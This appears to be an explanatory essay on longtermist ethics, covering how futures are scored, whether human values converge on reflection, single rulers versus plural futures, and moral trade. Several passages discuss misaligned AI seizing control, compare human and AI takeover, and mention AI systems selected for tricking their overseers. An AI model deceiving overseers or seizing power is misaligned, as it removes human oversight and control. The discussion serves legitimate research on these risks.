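# Moral trade and compromise when human values do not converge on reflection

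## Background: judging a future by values that people reach on reflection

People disagree about what would make the long-run future good. Some think happiness is the only thing worth having, while others would give up much of it for knowledge, freedom or the worship of God. Part of this disagreement comes from haste and missing information, and it would shrink if everyone had longer to think. Philosophers dispute how much would remain. If a lot would remain, it matters who controls the future and whether people with different values can strike deals about how to use it.

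### Scoring a future

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays on how good the future could be, compares futures on a scale from 0 to 1. MacAskill wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse. A future with nothing of value in it scores 0, as does human extinction if no morally valuable successor takes humanity's place. The best feasible future scores 1. This is a future humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well, at about the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. A future's score is its share of attainable value.

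Scores between 0 and 1 come from gambles. A future scores p if it is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future that is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction scores 0.5. Negative scores are defined similarly. A future scores −1 if a coin flip between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

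The method comes from expected utility theory, and it only works for people whose rankings are orderly enough. It cannot produce a scale for someone who thinks that certain pairs of futures cannot be compared. The ranking also does not settle which actions are morally permissible. A person can believe that a gamble is better than a sure thing and still think it very wrong to stake everyone's lives on it.

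MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that many futures that would strike people as truly wonderful score well below 0.5. This commits them to preferring a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over the certainty of one of these wonderful futures, which they acknowledge is unintuitive.

When the future is uncertain, its expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. In an illustration close to his own views, MacAskill gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future a score of 0.1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10. Making every surviving future as good as feasible, without changing the odds of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large.

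These scores exist only relative to someone's values. A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, might give a score close to 1 to a future in which galaxies are full of machines that feel intense bliss and do nothing else. Someone who also values friendship, understanding and autonomy for their own sake might score the same future close to 0. Both scores are correct by the values of the person giving them. They can't meaningfully be added together without further argument, because each person's scale runs from 0 to 1 by stipulation, which doesn't establish how a gain of 0.1 on one scale compares with a gain of 0.1 on the other.

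### Reflective values and convergence

People's current opinions are a poor standard for judging the far future, because many rest on errors that their holders would want to correct. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series, describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences, so better information would resolve their disagreement.

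Reflective values are what a person or system would value after long, well-informed thought of a kind they themselves endorse. The endorsement requirement rules out many other ways that values can change. For example, few people would accept values produced by a drug or a skilled propagandist as their own considered judgement.

Moral realists and antirealists can both judge a future by the values people reach on reflection. A realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and may hope that good reflection leads to them. An antirealist denies that such truths exist, but MacAskill suggests that antirealists can read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

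The definition leaves room for the same person to reach different values, depending on how they reflect. They have to decide how to settle conflicts among their own preferences, how much weight to give gut reactions against the appeal of a simple theory, and how far from their starting point they are willing to end up. They might also dislike the result. Forethought suspects that many people today would find their idealised selves undesirably alien and would not take their advice. So a person's reflective values can serve as a standard for judging a future, but they are a weak guide to what that person would do with power.

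Convergence means that different parties arrive at the same, or nearly the same, reflective values. Almost everyone already favours health, wealth and control over their own life, but this is weak evidence of convergence because these things are useful for nearly any purpose.

Two friends, Mara and Idris, disagree about what makes a life go well. Mara believes it depends on how good the life feels, and Idris believes it depends on how far the person gets what they want. Today they would pay for the same clinics and schools, because poor and sick people tend both to feel worse and to get less of what they want. If each could design new minds in any form, Mara's would tend towards steady, uniform bliss with hardly any wants. Idris's would have many wants, all of them met, but some of these minds might feel rather little. Each friend would then think the other was wasting resources. Their theories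 conflicted from the start, but the conflict did not matter until they could pursue their ideals this precisely.

Forethought compares moral reflection so far to a walk of ten metres. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but this is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. Even people who agree on a whole moral theory might not converge. Two hedonists who both want to maximise total pleasure still have to settle which experiences are best, and what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently. If no fact about the world answers such questions, it is hard to see why two people would settle on the same answer from a vast range of candidates.

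There are also reasons to think that people's values might converge on reflection. Advanced AI could help everyone reason far better and correct their factual and logical errors, which would greatly reduce moral disagreement if most of it comes from such errors. The arguments for one moral view might also turn out to be much stronger than the arguments for its rivals, or an excellent experience might itself incline whoever has it to believe that it is good.

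Forethought sets out three possibilities for what happens to values on reflection: almost nobody converges, humans converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens, or a fair share of all three groups converge. It finds the second possibility less plausible than the others, though many people believe it. Shared human preferences look too loose to steer people to one precise ideal, and anything strong enough to do so would probably work on other minds too. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) likewise calls the assumption that most humans would agree on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

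No one has observed how a person's values change over a thousand years of reflection, so these arguments rest on plausibility. Values may also converge only in part. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats it as reasonably likely that people will keep some aims particular to them alongside widely shared ones.

### Linear and satiable values

How much a lasting disagreement costs depends partly on how much of the universe each side needs.

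Linear values are values on which twice the resources yield twice the value, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing, is the standard example. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that civilisation could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filling all of them scores 1 on linear values, one that fills only the Milky Way while the others go to waste scores one 20-billionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best uses of matter and energy to produce far more value per unit than nearly all other uses, so a person with linear values needs most of the universe to be used, and almost all of it for something quite specific.

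Satiable values are values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. If, for some person, each well-used galaxy closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap to perfection, the first galaxy takes the score to 0.9 out of 1, the second to 0.99 and the third to 0.999. The other 20 billion or so galaxies can add less than 0.001 in total. Some people might be content with much less than a galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all free and wonderfully happy, with nature on Earth restored and very little suffering anywhere. Plenty of people would, at least before much reflection, call that about as good as things can get.

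The two kinds of values rank risky options very differently. By linear values, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. Even a perfect Milky Way would be worth less than a hundred-thousandth as much as the gamble. Many people find this preference fanatical, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit.

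However, an upper limit does not necessarily make someone easy to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, including whatever distant alien civilisations contribute. Humanity's own contribution would then cover only a tiny part of the value curve, and a short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the person's values would be linear for practical purposes. Values are satiable only if the limit applies to what humanity itself adds and is low enough for humanity to approach.

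A further difficulty arises if a person totals the good and the bad separately and applies a limit to the good. A civilisation across 10²² stars in which just one part in 10²² is bad still contains a whole star system of bad things. A person who weighs good and bad alike, and thinks that one star system of utopia gets most of the way to the best feasible future, must then think that one star system of misery takes just as much away. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this way of counting as more natural than subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit, and they conclude that few plausible views are easy to satisfy. Their case is weaker against someone who does subtract first, though they think that position has serious problems too.

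One person can hold both kinds of values. Most people's desire for their own comfort fades fairly quickly as they get richer, while their desire to help others fades more slowly. Forethought infers that if decision-makers become millions of times richer than today, most resources will go to whichever of their desires fade slowest. Those desires need not be kind, since somebody might want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or ever more shrines in their own honour. Present-day giving offers little reassurance. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their combined wealth could earn at a 5% real return.

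### Three arrangements of power

A single ruler is one human autocrat, or one AI system, with lasting control of nearly all resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first waves of space settlement would capture essentially all the resources that anyone will ever have, and that their owners might be able to defend them indefinitely. Whoever held power at that point could decide how almost all of those resources are used.

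The human autocrat is someone who uses AI to take over the world. A small group that does this counts as a single ruler here if it acts on one set of values. The autocrat's values then determine how the resources get used, whether or not the autocrat reached them on reflection.

A misaligned AI is a system with goals that its developers did not intend it to have. If it takes control, humans might die or might survive without power, but either way the AI would still put resources to some use. MacAskill's series groups misaligned takeover with extinction as an outcome of roughly zero value. The scale does not require this, because a person's score for the future would rise above 0 if the AI filled a galaxy with beings whose lives that person would value on reflection. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks it plausible that takeover by a human autocrat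 would be worse than takeover by an AI.

In a plural future, many parties with different values each hold lasting power over some resources, which they can use or bargain with. The parties could be individuals, nations, religious communities or AI systems. Their shares could be very unequal. For example, one group might hold the Milky Way while another holds every other galaxy. A world government that decided everything by majority vote might not count as plural, since a permanent minority could end up controlling nothing.

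If humans and AI systems do not converge on the same values after reflection, a future under any single ruler might score close to zero by the reflective values of nearly everyone else. In a plural future, the parties could bargain and make moral trades, which are exchanges that each side thinks, by its own moral view, improve the world or better fulfil its duties. Would this recover much of the lost value?

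## The claim that without convergence every single ruler is about equally bad

Suppose power will end up with a single ruler. How much does it matter whether that ruler is a human or an AI system? If values do not converge on reflection, one argument concludes that it hardly matters, because either ruler would waste almost everything:

1. The best futures are a narrow target. Only a small range of futures scores well on any one set of reflective values.
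2. Human reflective values do not converge on one target.
3. A single ruler spends nearly everything on the ruler's own values.
4. So a human ruler and an AI ruler both score near zero by anyone else's reflective values.

Forethought asks whether a closely related argument gives each person a reason to seek as much power as possible. It also reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed nearly the opposite. They thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes a future valuable, coming to care about that, and bringing such a future about.

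### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5. They then consider a case where humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. They call someone's values fussy if, by those values, a mostly great future would be very unlikely in that case (they suggest a chance below 1%), and easygoing if it would be fairly likely. They conclude that most plausible values are fussy.

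Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in part that a single mistake can ruin a future that otherwise looks wonderful. A rich and free society might design digital minds to enjoy serving humans, even though owning a mind is wrong however content it is. Or it might fill the galaxies with copies of one excellent life, but variety matters a great deal. The people living there might not feel that anything was missing. They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong.

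They illustrate the point with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is also worth only about 0.03, even though its factors average 0.73.

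Much of this result comes from multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, the future with one bad flaw would keep most of its value. The model also treats the factors as independent, but a society's wisdom might affect how well it does on all of them. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17. So the model shows how a target could be narrow, but it gives little evidence about how narrow the real one is.

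Moorhouse and MacAskill make a separate argument about people with linear values, based on how unequal different uses of resources are in value. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that someone who is merely unsure whether a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest should still expect those few to account for most of the attainable value.

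The exception is a person with satiable values who subtracts the bad from the good before applying any limit. Such a person could score a ruler's future close to 1 as long as the good outweighed the bad by roughly one star system's worth of utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has strange results. A future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things would be no better than extinction, yet adding a utopia around one star would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future can easily outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

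Many people may still hold values of this kind, and the choice of ruler could matter a great deal to them. A ruler who left the rest of humanity one trillionth of the 10²² stars within reach would leave it ten billion stars. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks it reasonably likely that even a misaligned AI would spare humanity, because it might give a little weight to what living people want. If one ruler would do this and another would not, a person who is easy to satisfy might score the first ruler's future at 0.9 and the second's at 0.

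Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that being unsure which kind of values one would hold on reflection does not make the target much wider, because the methods of comparison they find most plausible give linear values more weight. Someone who gave one-third credence to linear values and two-thirds to easygoing ones could instead average the scores, which might put a common-sense utopia at a little over 0.5. They object that averaging makes an arbitrary choice, since it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view.

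### Whether reflection leads people to one target

Forethought's main argument against convergence is that moral outlooks have too many free parameters, which are questions that no fact settles if there are no moral truths. Hedonists, for example, have to choose which experiences are best. People who reject hedonism have more to settle: which theory of a good life is right, whether anything matters besides wellbeing, and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. If they think a good adds less value the more of it there is, they also have to settle the exact mathematical form of the decline.

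Small disagreements could add up. Suppose two people have twenty such questions to settle and a 90% chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, they have about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them, or about 0.5% with fifty questions. Real questions are probably not independent, because a person who prefers the simpler answer to one will often prefer it for others. Disagreement also does little damage if both answers favour much the same futures, but Greenblatt suspects that it would often do a lot. He guesses that even if two parties both want to create good experiences, by one party's standards the other could easily get 100 times less value from the same computing power.

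Past moral change seems to be evidence that values converge. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, has found that societies tend to move towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. But Forethought gives several explanations for these changes that would not carry over to the far future. For example, liberal values may have spread because of who happened to win the major wars, or because they suit industrial economies that depend on human labour.

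People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A single ruler would face no such pressure. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes a related worry, called "human non-alignment": people who broadly agree on good outcomes today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic.

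If there are moral truths, free parameters are less of a problem, because there are correct answers for people to find. Forethought thinks convergence is more likely in this case, but that it is far from certain to improve what people do. The truth might strike most people as alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices. If they are wrong, people could learn the truth and ignore it, just as many now believe they should give more to charity but don't.

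The free-parameters argument is therefore strongest against exact agreement among people whose values don't depend on any standard outside themselves. It is much weaker against rough agreement, which is enough for anyone who considers a wide range of outcomes good. The first two premises support each other here, since the narrower that range is, the more closely people have to agree to reach an outcome within it.

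### What a ruler would do with everything

A ruler might want only comfort and safety. One planet could provide both, and the ruler would then have to decide what to do with the rest of the universe. If the ruler left it empty, people with linear values would value the future at close to zero. If the ruler let others take and keep it, the ruler would no longer hold all the power. And if the ruler had even a weak desire that never went away, satisfying it could use up everything left over.

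A ruler who wants to do good looks more promising. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do a particular thing one believes is good from wanting to do whatever is good. A ruler of the first kind who was devoted to, say, restoring wild nature would not change course on learning that something else was better. A ruler of the second kind could ask AI systems to simulate billions of lines of reflection, each covering millions of years, and act on the results.

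Without convergence, all this thinking would lead only to that ruler's own reflective values. The ruler might also not use AI this way. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and then ask them how to put it into practice. Forethought gives the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Few people would let this suspicion decide what they buy.

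A ruler with different aims might still produce some of what other people value as a by-product. Nearly any large project requires knowledge and engineering, and perhaps minds that get what they want. People who think some of these things are good in themselves would score that future above zero. But someone who wants books only to be well read will end up with far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Greenblatt expects that nearly all the moral value in the future will come from people who set out to create it, and that production for other purposes will use only a tiny fraction of computing power. If so, by-products will add little to the future's score.

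### Three possibilities for convergence

Forethought's three possibilities for what happens on reflection have different implications for a human ruler and an AI ruler.

| Who converges on reflection | Future under a human ruler | Future under an AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Near zero for nearly everyone else | Near zero for nearly everyone else |
| Humans, but not AI systems or aliens | Possibly high for most humans, if the ruler reflects and acts on the result | Near zero for most humans |
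| A fair share of humans, AI systems and aliens | Possibly high, if the ruler is among those who converge and acts on it | Possibly high, on the same conditions |

A person with fussy values has a large and systematic reason to prefer the human ruler only if humans alone converge. Forethought finds this possibility the least plausible, because it doubts that anything would draw humans, and only humans, to one precise ideal. The same objection applies to convergence within some other group, such as the person's own nation or religion.

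Greenblatt disagrees. He expects substantial convergence among humans who think carefully about morality, but notably less between himself and AI systems, because he thinks current training methods are likely to give AI systems complex and oddly specific values. He adds that if most humans and most AI systems are selfish, this counts equally against both, so the comparison should focus on those that are altruistic and thoughtful. That works for a society in which thoughtful people have a share of the resources. But if a single ruler controls all the resources and isn't thoughtful, the thoughtful people elsewhere have none to use.

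The case for indifference also depends on nearly ruling out the possibility that humans converge with one another but not with AIs. Suppose someone gives this possibility a 5% chance and thinks that, if it is true, a human ruler has a one-in-five chance of reflecting well and acting on the result, which would produce a future with a score of 0.5. This adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the expected score of a human ruler and nothing to that of an AI. That may be more than the rest of either ruler's expected score.

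Forethought argues that people should mostly act as if broad convergence is true, because they can achieve more if it is. If nobody converges, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold might improve the future by about a millionth of what they would achieve with total control. With broad convergence, Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to improving humanity's prospects could do better than that without seeking power.

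MacAskill gives a further reason, which he considers much more debatable. If almost nobody converges, he thinks his own reflective values are likely to be closer to present-day common sense and less likely to be cosmic in ambition. This is a problem for the argument about rulers, which needs values that don't converge and are hard to satisfy. For someone like MacAskill, evidence against convergence might also be evidence that his own values are easier to satisfy than he thought.

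### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson compares human and AI takeover by asking how well each ruler would live up to human moral standards. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still rewards many subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers can choose which behaviour they reward in an AI system and can monitor it much more closely than anyone can monitor a child. The AI models of early 2025 struck Davidson as much nicer, more patient and more honest than humans.

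Most humans and most AI systems would never seize power, so Davidson asks what the ones that did would be like. He thinks that whether someone would seize power depends less on their long-term goals than on their restraint, including their respect for the law and for other people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to teach the system restraint, but it would be only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. A human who took over would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some humans are sadistic or vengeful, which he considers much less likely in an AI. Overall, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

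Davidson describes this as a rough research note and gives several reasons for doubt. Future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. A system that came to value well-organised code and steady progress might fill the universe with things that no human would value. In the forum version of his note, he accepts that an AI is more likely than a human to have very alien values and produce nothing of value. And a human autocrat who was already rich and secure would have less reason to mistreat people than one still fighting for power.

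An earlier exchange on an effective altruism forum covers some of the same ground. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked for the best case that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and he and Greenblatt ended up debating how bad an AI takeover would be. Greenblatt argued that a takeover would be strong evidence that the AI's makers had failed to give it the values they wanted. In his example, developers selected systems for good results and so favoured those that tricked their overseers. Barnett replied that evolution and culture reward deception in humans too, and that people often would not do what they say they would if they became world dictator. He also thought it very unlikely that systems trained on human data would have values more alien than those of actual aliens.

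For people with linear values who do not expect convergence, most of these points about character matter less than they seem to. A kind ruler who fills the universe with pleasant lives of the wrong sort would still score close to zero. Cruelty matters more, because it can bring the score well below zero. A ruler with unusual aims is unlikely to produce the worst possible things by accident, but a sadist would try to. Suppose the worst use of a galaxy is as bad as the best use is good. Then a ruler who used 1% of all resources for torture and wasted the rest would score −0.01, which is further from zero than many of the positive scores in this debate. People who think that suffering outweighs happiness would give a much lower score. So the claim that all rulers are about equally bad has to exclude cruel ones, and Davidson's argument is largely about how likely those are.

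### Differences and ratios

Greenblatt guessed that a future under an AI that had seized power would be worth 10–30% as much as one under human control, and that handing the universe to aliens would be worth 50–90% as much. Barnett valued aligned AI at 100% and unaligned AI at 15% if built immediately. If humanity waited a century, he put them at 50% and 25%. The value of aligned AI falls because he cares most about people alive today and their communities, and many of these will be gone by then.

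These are quick guesses. Barnett wrote that he had not thought much about his exact numbers, and Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question. Neither compared an AI with a human autocrat. Greenblatt's baseline is human control in general, and he contrasts AI rule with the decisions of existing Western institutions and AI companies.

The percentages are also ratios, so they do not show where either future falls on a scale from extinction to the best feasible future. MacAskill's estimate is more useful for that. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% because of arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer study. His estimate covers every way the future might go, including futures in which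 many people share power, so a future under a single ruler could score much lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best attainable future scores 1, a future under human control scores 0.05, and one under an AI ruler is worth 10–30% as much as the human-controlled one, or 0.005 to 0.015. The human-controlled future is then worth at least three times as much as the AI-ruled one, but the gap between them is less than 0.05, so at least 95% of the attainable value does not depend on which of the two happens.

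The contrast is sharper for rulers whose values are far from one's own. If a human ruler scores 0.001 and an AI ruler scores 0.00001, the human is a hundred times better, but the difference is 0.00099, less than a thousandth of what is attainable. Replacing the AI with the human would be worth about as much as replacing extinction with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future. "About equally poor" is therefore a claim about differences, and it can be true even when one ruler is many times better than the other.

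A small difference on this scale can still be huge by ordinary standards. For someone with linear values, a score of 0.00001 is worth as much as 200,000 galaxies filled with an ideal society, and 0.001 is worth as much as 20 million. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 question-and-answer session, Moorhouse warned that scoring futures as fractions of the best can make a low-scoring one sound barren. A future at 0.00001 could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has ever experienced. Someone who cared about such things and had to choose between these two rulers would have strong reason to choose the human.

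The argument goes wrong by assuming, without saying so, that a single ruler is the only kind of outcome to compare. Suppose the human ruler scores 0.001, the AI ruler 0.00001, and a plural future in which the parties trade scores 0.2. Moving one percentage point of probability from the human ruler to the plural future would raise the expected score by 0.00199, about twice as much as replacing a certain AI ruler with a certain human one. The figure of 0.2 is invented, and whether a plural future could score that well depends on what people with different values can gain from dealing with one another.

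## Moral trade: how people who disagree about values can both gain

Two people with different values can both gain from a deal even if neither changes the other's mind. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two close friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally and usually eats meat, but he gives a tenth of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. Each is frustrated that the other won't make what looks like a small sacrifice. So they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time.

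Because Paul changed his diet, several hundred dollars a year go to the poor, which he thinks is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such causes and wouldn't have given 1% of her income for their sake alone, but she has roughly doubled her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

### What counts as moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Ordinary trade depends on differences in tastes, needs or resources. Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign may both think the swap makes the world better, but it is possible because one charity needs a car and the other needs a website, so Ord doesn't count it as moral trade, even if the directors disagree about ethics.

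A moral trade is pure if both sides think the result is morally better, and mixed if one side gains in some other way. Victoria could make a mixed trade by paying a stranger to give up meat. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* describes a larger deal that is at least partly mixed. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 similar deals.

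If Victoria had persuaded Paul that animals matter, he would have given up meat without her donations. Their trade leaves both moral views unchanged, so it could still work between people whose values never converge. Moral trade also differs from an alliance, in which people already want the same thing. A utilitarian and a Hindu might campaign together for vegetarianism for very different reasons, but they have nothing to exchange.

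A compromise is a moral trade only if each party does better, by its own moral view, than its fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. For Victoria and Paul, the fallback is to carry on as before. A minority that puts up with a law it hates because it can't stop the majority from passing it has not made a moral trade.

People can trade even when they directly oppose each other. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Rebecca would then think Christopher's donation cancels only half of hers, leaving the equivalent of a $500 donation to her cause. She should still take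 the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own campaign.

Sometimes the parties have to invent an option that both prefer. Suppose two people would achieve much more by working on one project together for an afternoon, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. They could flip a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers.

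Pelc would use the term more narrowly. He thinks each side in a moral trade wants the other to act differently, and would be happiest if the other shared its values. He contrasts this with two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that each can keep their holy days. Neither minds what the other does on those days, so Pelc calls this ordinary trade. Ord's definition seems to include this, because the swap depends on the colleagues having different religious duties. Either way, both colleagues meet their duties better than they could have alone.

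### Trusting the other side

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. He separates it into two problems, the first of which is a lack of factual trust, or confidence that the other side will keep its word. Someone who buys apples can look at them before paying, but Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. She could ask him once a year how he is getting on, and he could ask to see her donation receipts. If they expect the deal to continue for many years, each has a reason to keep to it. Strangers could put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and anyone who breaks the deal loses it.

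Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to give up meat anyway. Escrow doesn't help with this, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Longer deals make the problem worse, because people find it hard to predict what they would otherwise be doing in ten years. Ord suggests deals that last about a year, between friends or people whose character is well known.

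People might also start behaving badly so that others will pay them to stop. Someone who doesn't care about animals, for example, could start eating meat for this reason. Ord accepts that this could use up much of the gain from moral trade, but doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers were doing harm. This may be too hopeful, since each buyer might think their own offer does good while all the offers together encourage more people to eat meat.

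A party's moral theory also affects how far others can trust that party to keep a deal. Under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break a deal if doing so has better results and brings no penalty or damage to their reputation. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise is a safer partner.

Voters have made trades of this kind despite these problems. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched people in different states. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Thousands of people could post offers, but they couldn't check how their partners voted. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal if people made them honestly and without payment.

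A website called Repledge tried to do the same for political donations in 2012. It planned to match Democratic donors with Republican ones and send the matched money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade. Ord suspects that legal uncertainty was the reason, since the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 when Repledge's founder asked for advice. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved the site and that it failed for lack of money.

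### What advanced AI would change

Forethought expects advanced AI to remove several obstacles to moral trade. Superintelligent systems could enable iron-clad contracts, so the parties would not need to trust each other. Arranging a deal would usually take very few resources compared with the gains. People could also have huge numbers of AI delegates looking for deals that nobody would notice today.

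Fully enforceable contracts would deal with factual trust, but they could not establish what a party would have done without the deal. This matters less when people trade resources than when one party pays another not to do something. Someone who buys vegetables doesn't worry that the greengrocer was about to give them away, and someone who exchanges a planet for a distant galaxy would have little reason to worry either.

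Some reasons for trade might fade. People often buy and sell shares because they disagree about what will happen, and they would disagree less if they all had superintelligent advice. Forethought lists four differences that could last even in a civilisation with the best possible technology:

- Groups may want different kinds of resource. One might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Each could give up its claim to what the other wants.
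- They may care about different locations. A group attached to our solar system could offer its share of distant galaxies to a group that doesn't mind where its resources are.
- They may want resources at different times. A group that wants to help people alive now could take its share early and leave more for a patient group later.
- They may have different attitudes to risk. Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could exchange its claim there for a smaller but certain one nearby.

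Two groups can also gain by using the same resources together. Suppose Mara values bliss and Idris values getting what one wants. They might jointly create minds that feel bliss and have many wants, all of them met. Such minds would be a hybrid good, meaning a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more views. If they scored almost as highly on each view as that view's own ideal, the two views would be resource-compatible.

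Views that look similar may be hard to combine. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both think worship is extremely important but worship different gods. No single act of worship can serve both gods, so each might gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Forethought also doubts that two parties with linear values would usually gain much from trading with each other, since each probably needs its resources for something very specific.

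AI would not remove all the other obstacles. A few people might hold all the power, leaving nobody to bargain for many values. A majority could ban things that only a minority cares about. A party could also make threats instead of offers.

### Sharing control instead of fighting for it

The parties might prefer to fight for control of everything instead of trading. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to keep ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. The first side to control a highly capable AI system gets to decide. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

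They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and perhaps add lifelike robot animals that can't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would find this about 60% as good as victory, so both would get 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50 on average. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how both sides can gain if they care most about different things.

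He suggests that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning, as the political scientist James Fearon argued about states that might otherwise go to war. The stronger side would therefore get more, whatever the merits of its values.

Whether a party gains from sharing depends on how it values additional resources. A party with linear values is indifferent between half the universe for certain and a 50% chance of all of it, so it gains from an agreement only if fighting would destroy something, or if the parties can trade or cooperate in some other way. A party for whom value grows faster than resources would rather gamble. Tomasik, who thinks such values are rare, imagines someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. If all the matter in the universe is M, a 50% chance of using it all is worth M²/2 to this person, while half of it for certain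 is worth only M²/4.

Even parties that would gain from sharing often fight. Two equally matched bull seals could divide a harem of 100 cows and both avoid injury, but they may be unable to judge the odds without fighting. People can also disagree about their chances, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Tomasik offers similar explanations for why opposed charities don't cancel out donations. Each may overrate its own effectiveness, and some donors may care more about showing loyalty than about changing policy.

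Distance would make deals harder to check. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light-years across. If representatives met at its centre, the furthest would need 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to get back. The rulers of a galaxy could also break an agreement and destroy any inspectors. Tomasik suggests placing a balance of factions in every galaxy so that they can restrain one another. Alternatively, the parties could agree how to divide the universe before the first ships leave. That agreement would hold only if the ships' AI systems kept the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve.

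### Deals that have to come early

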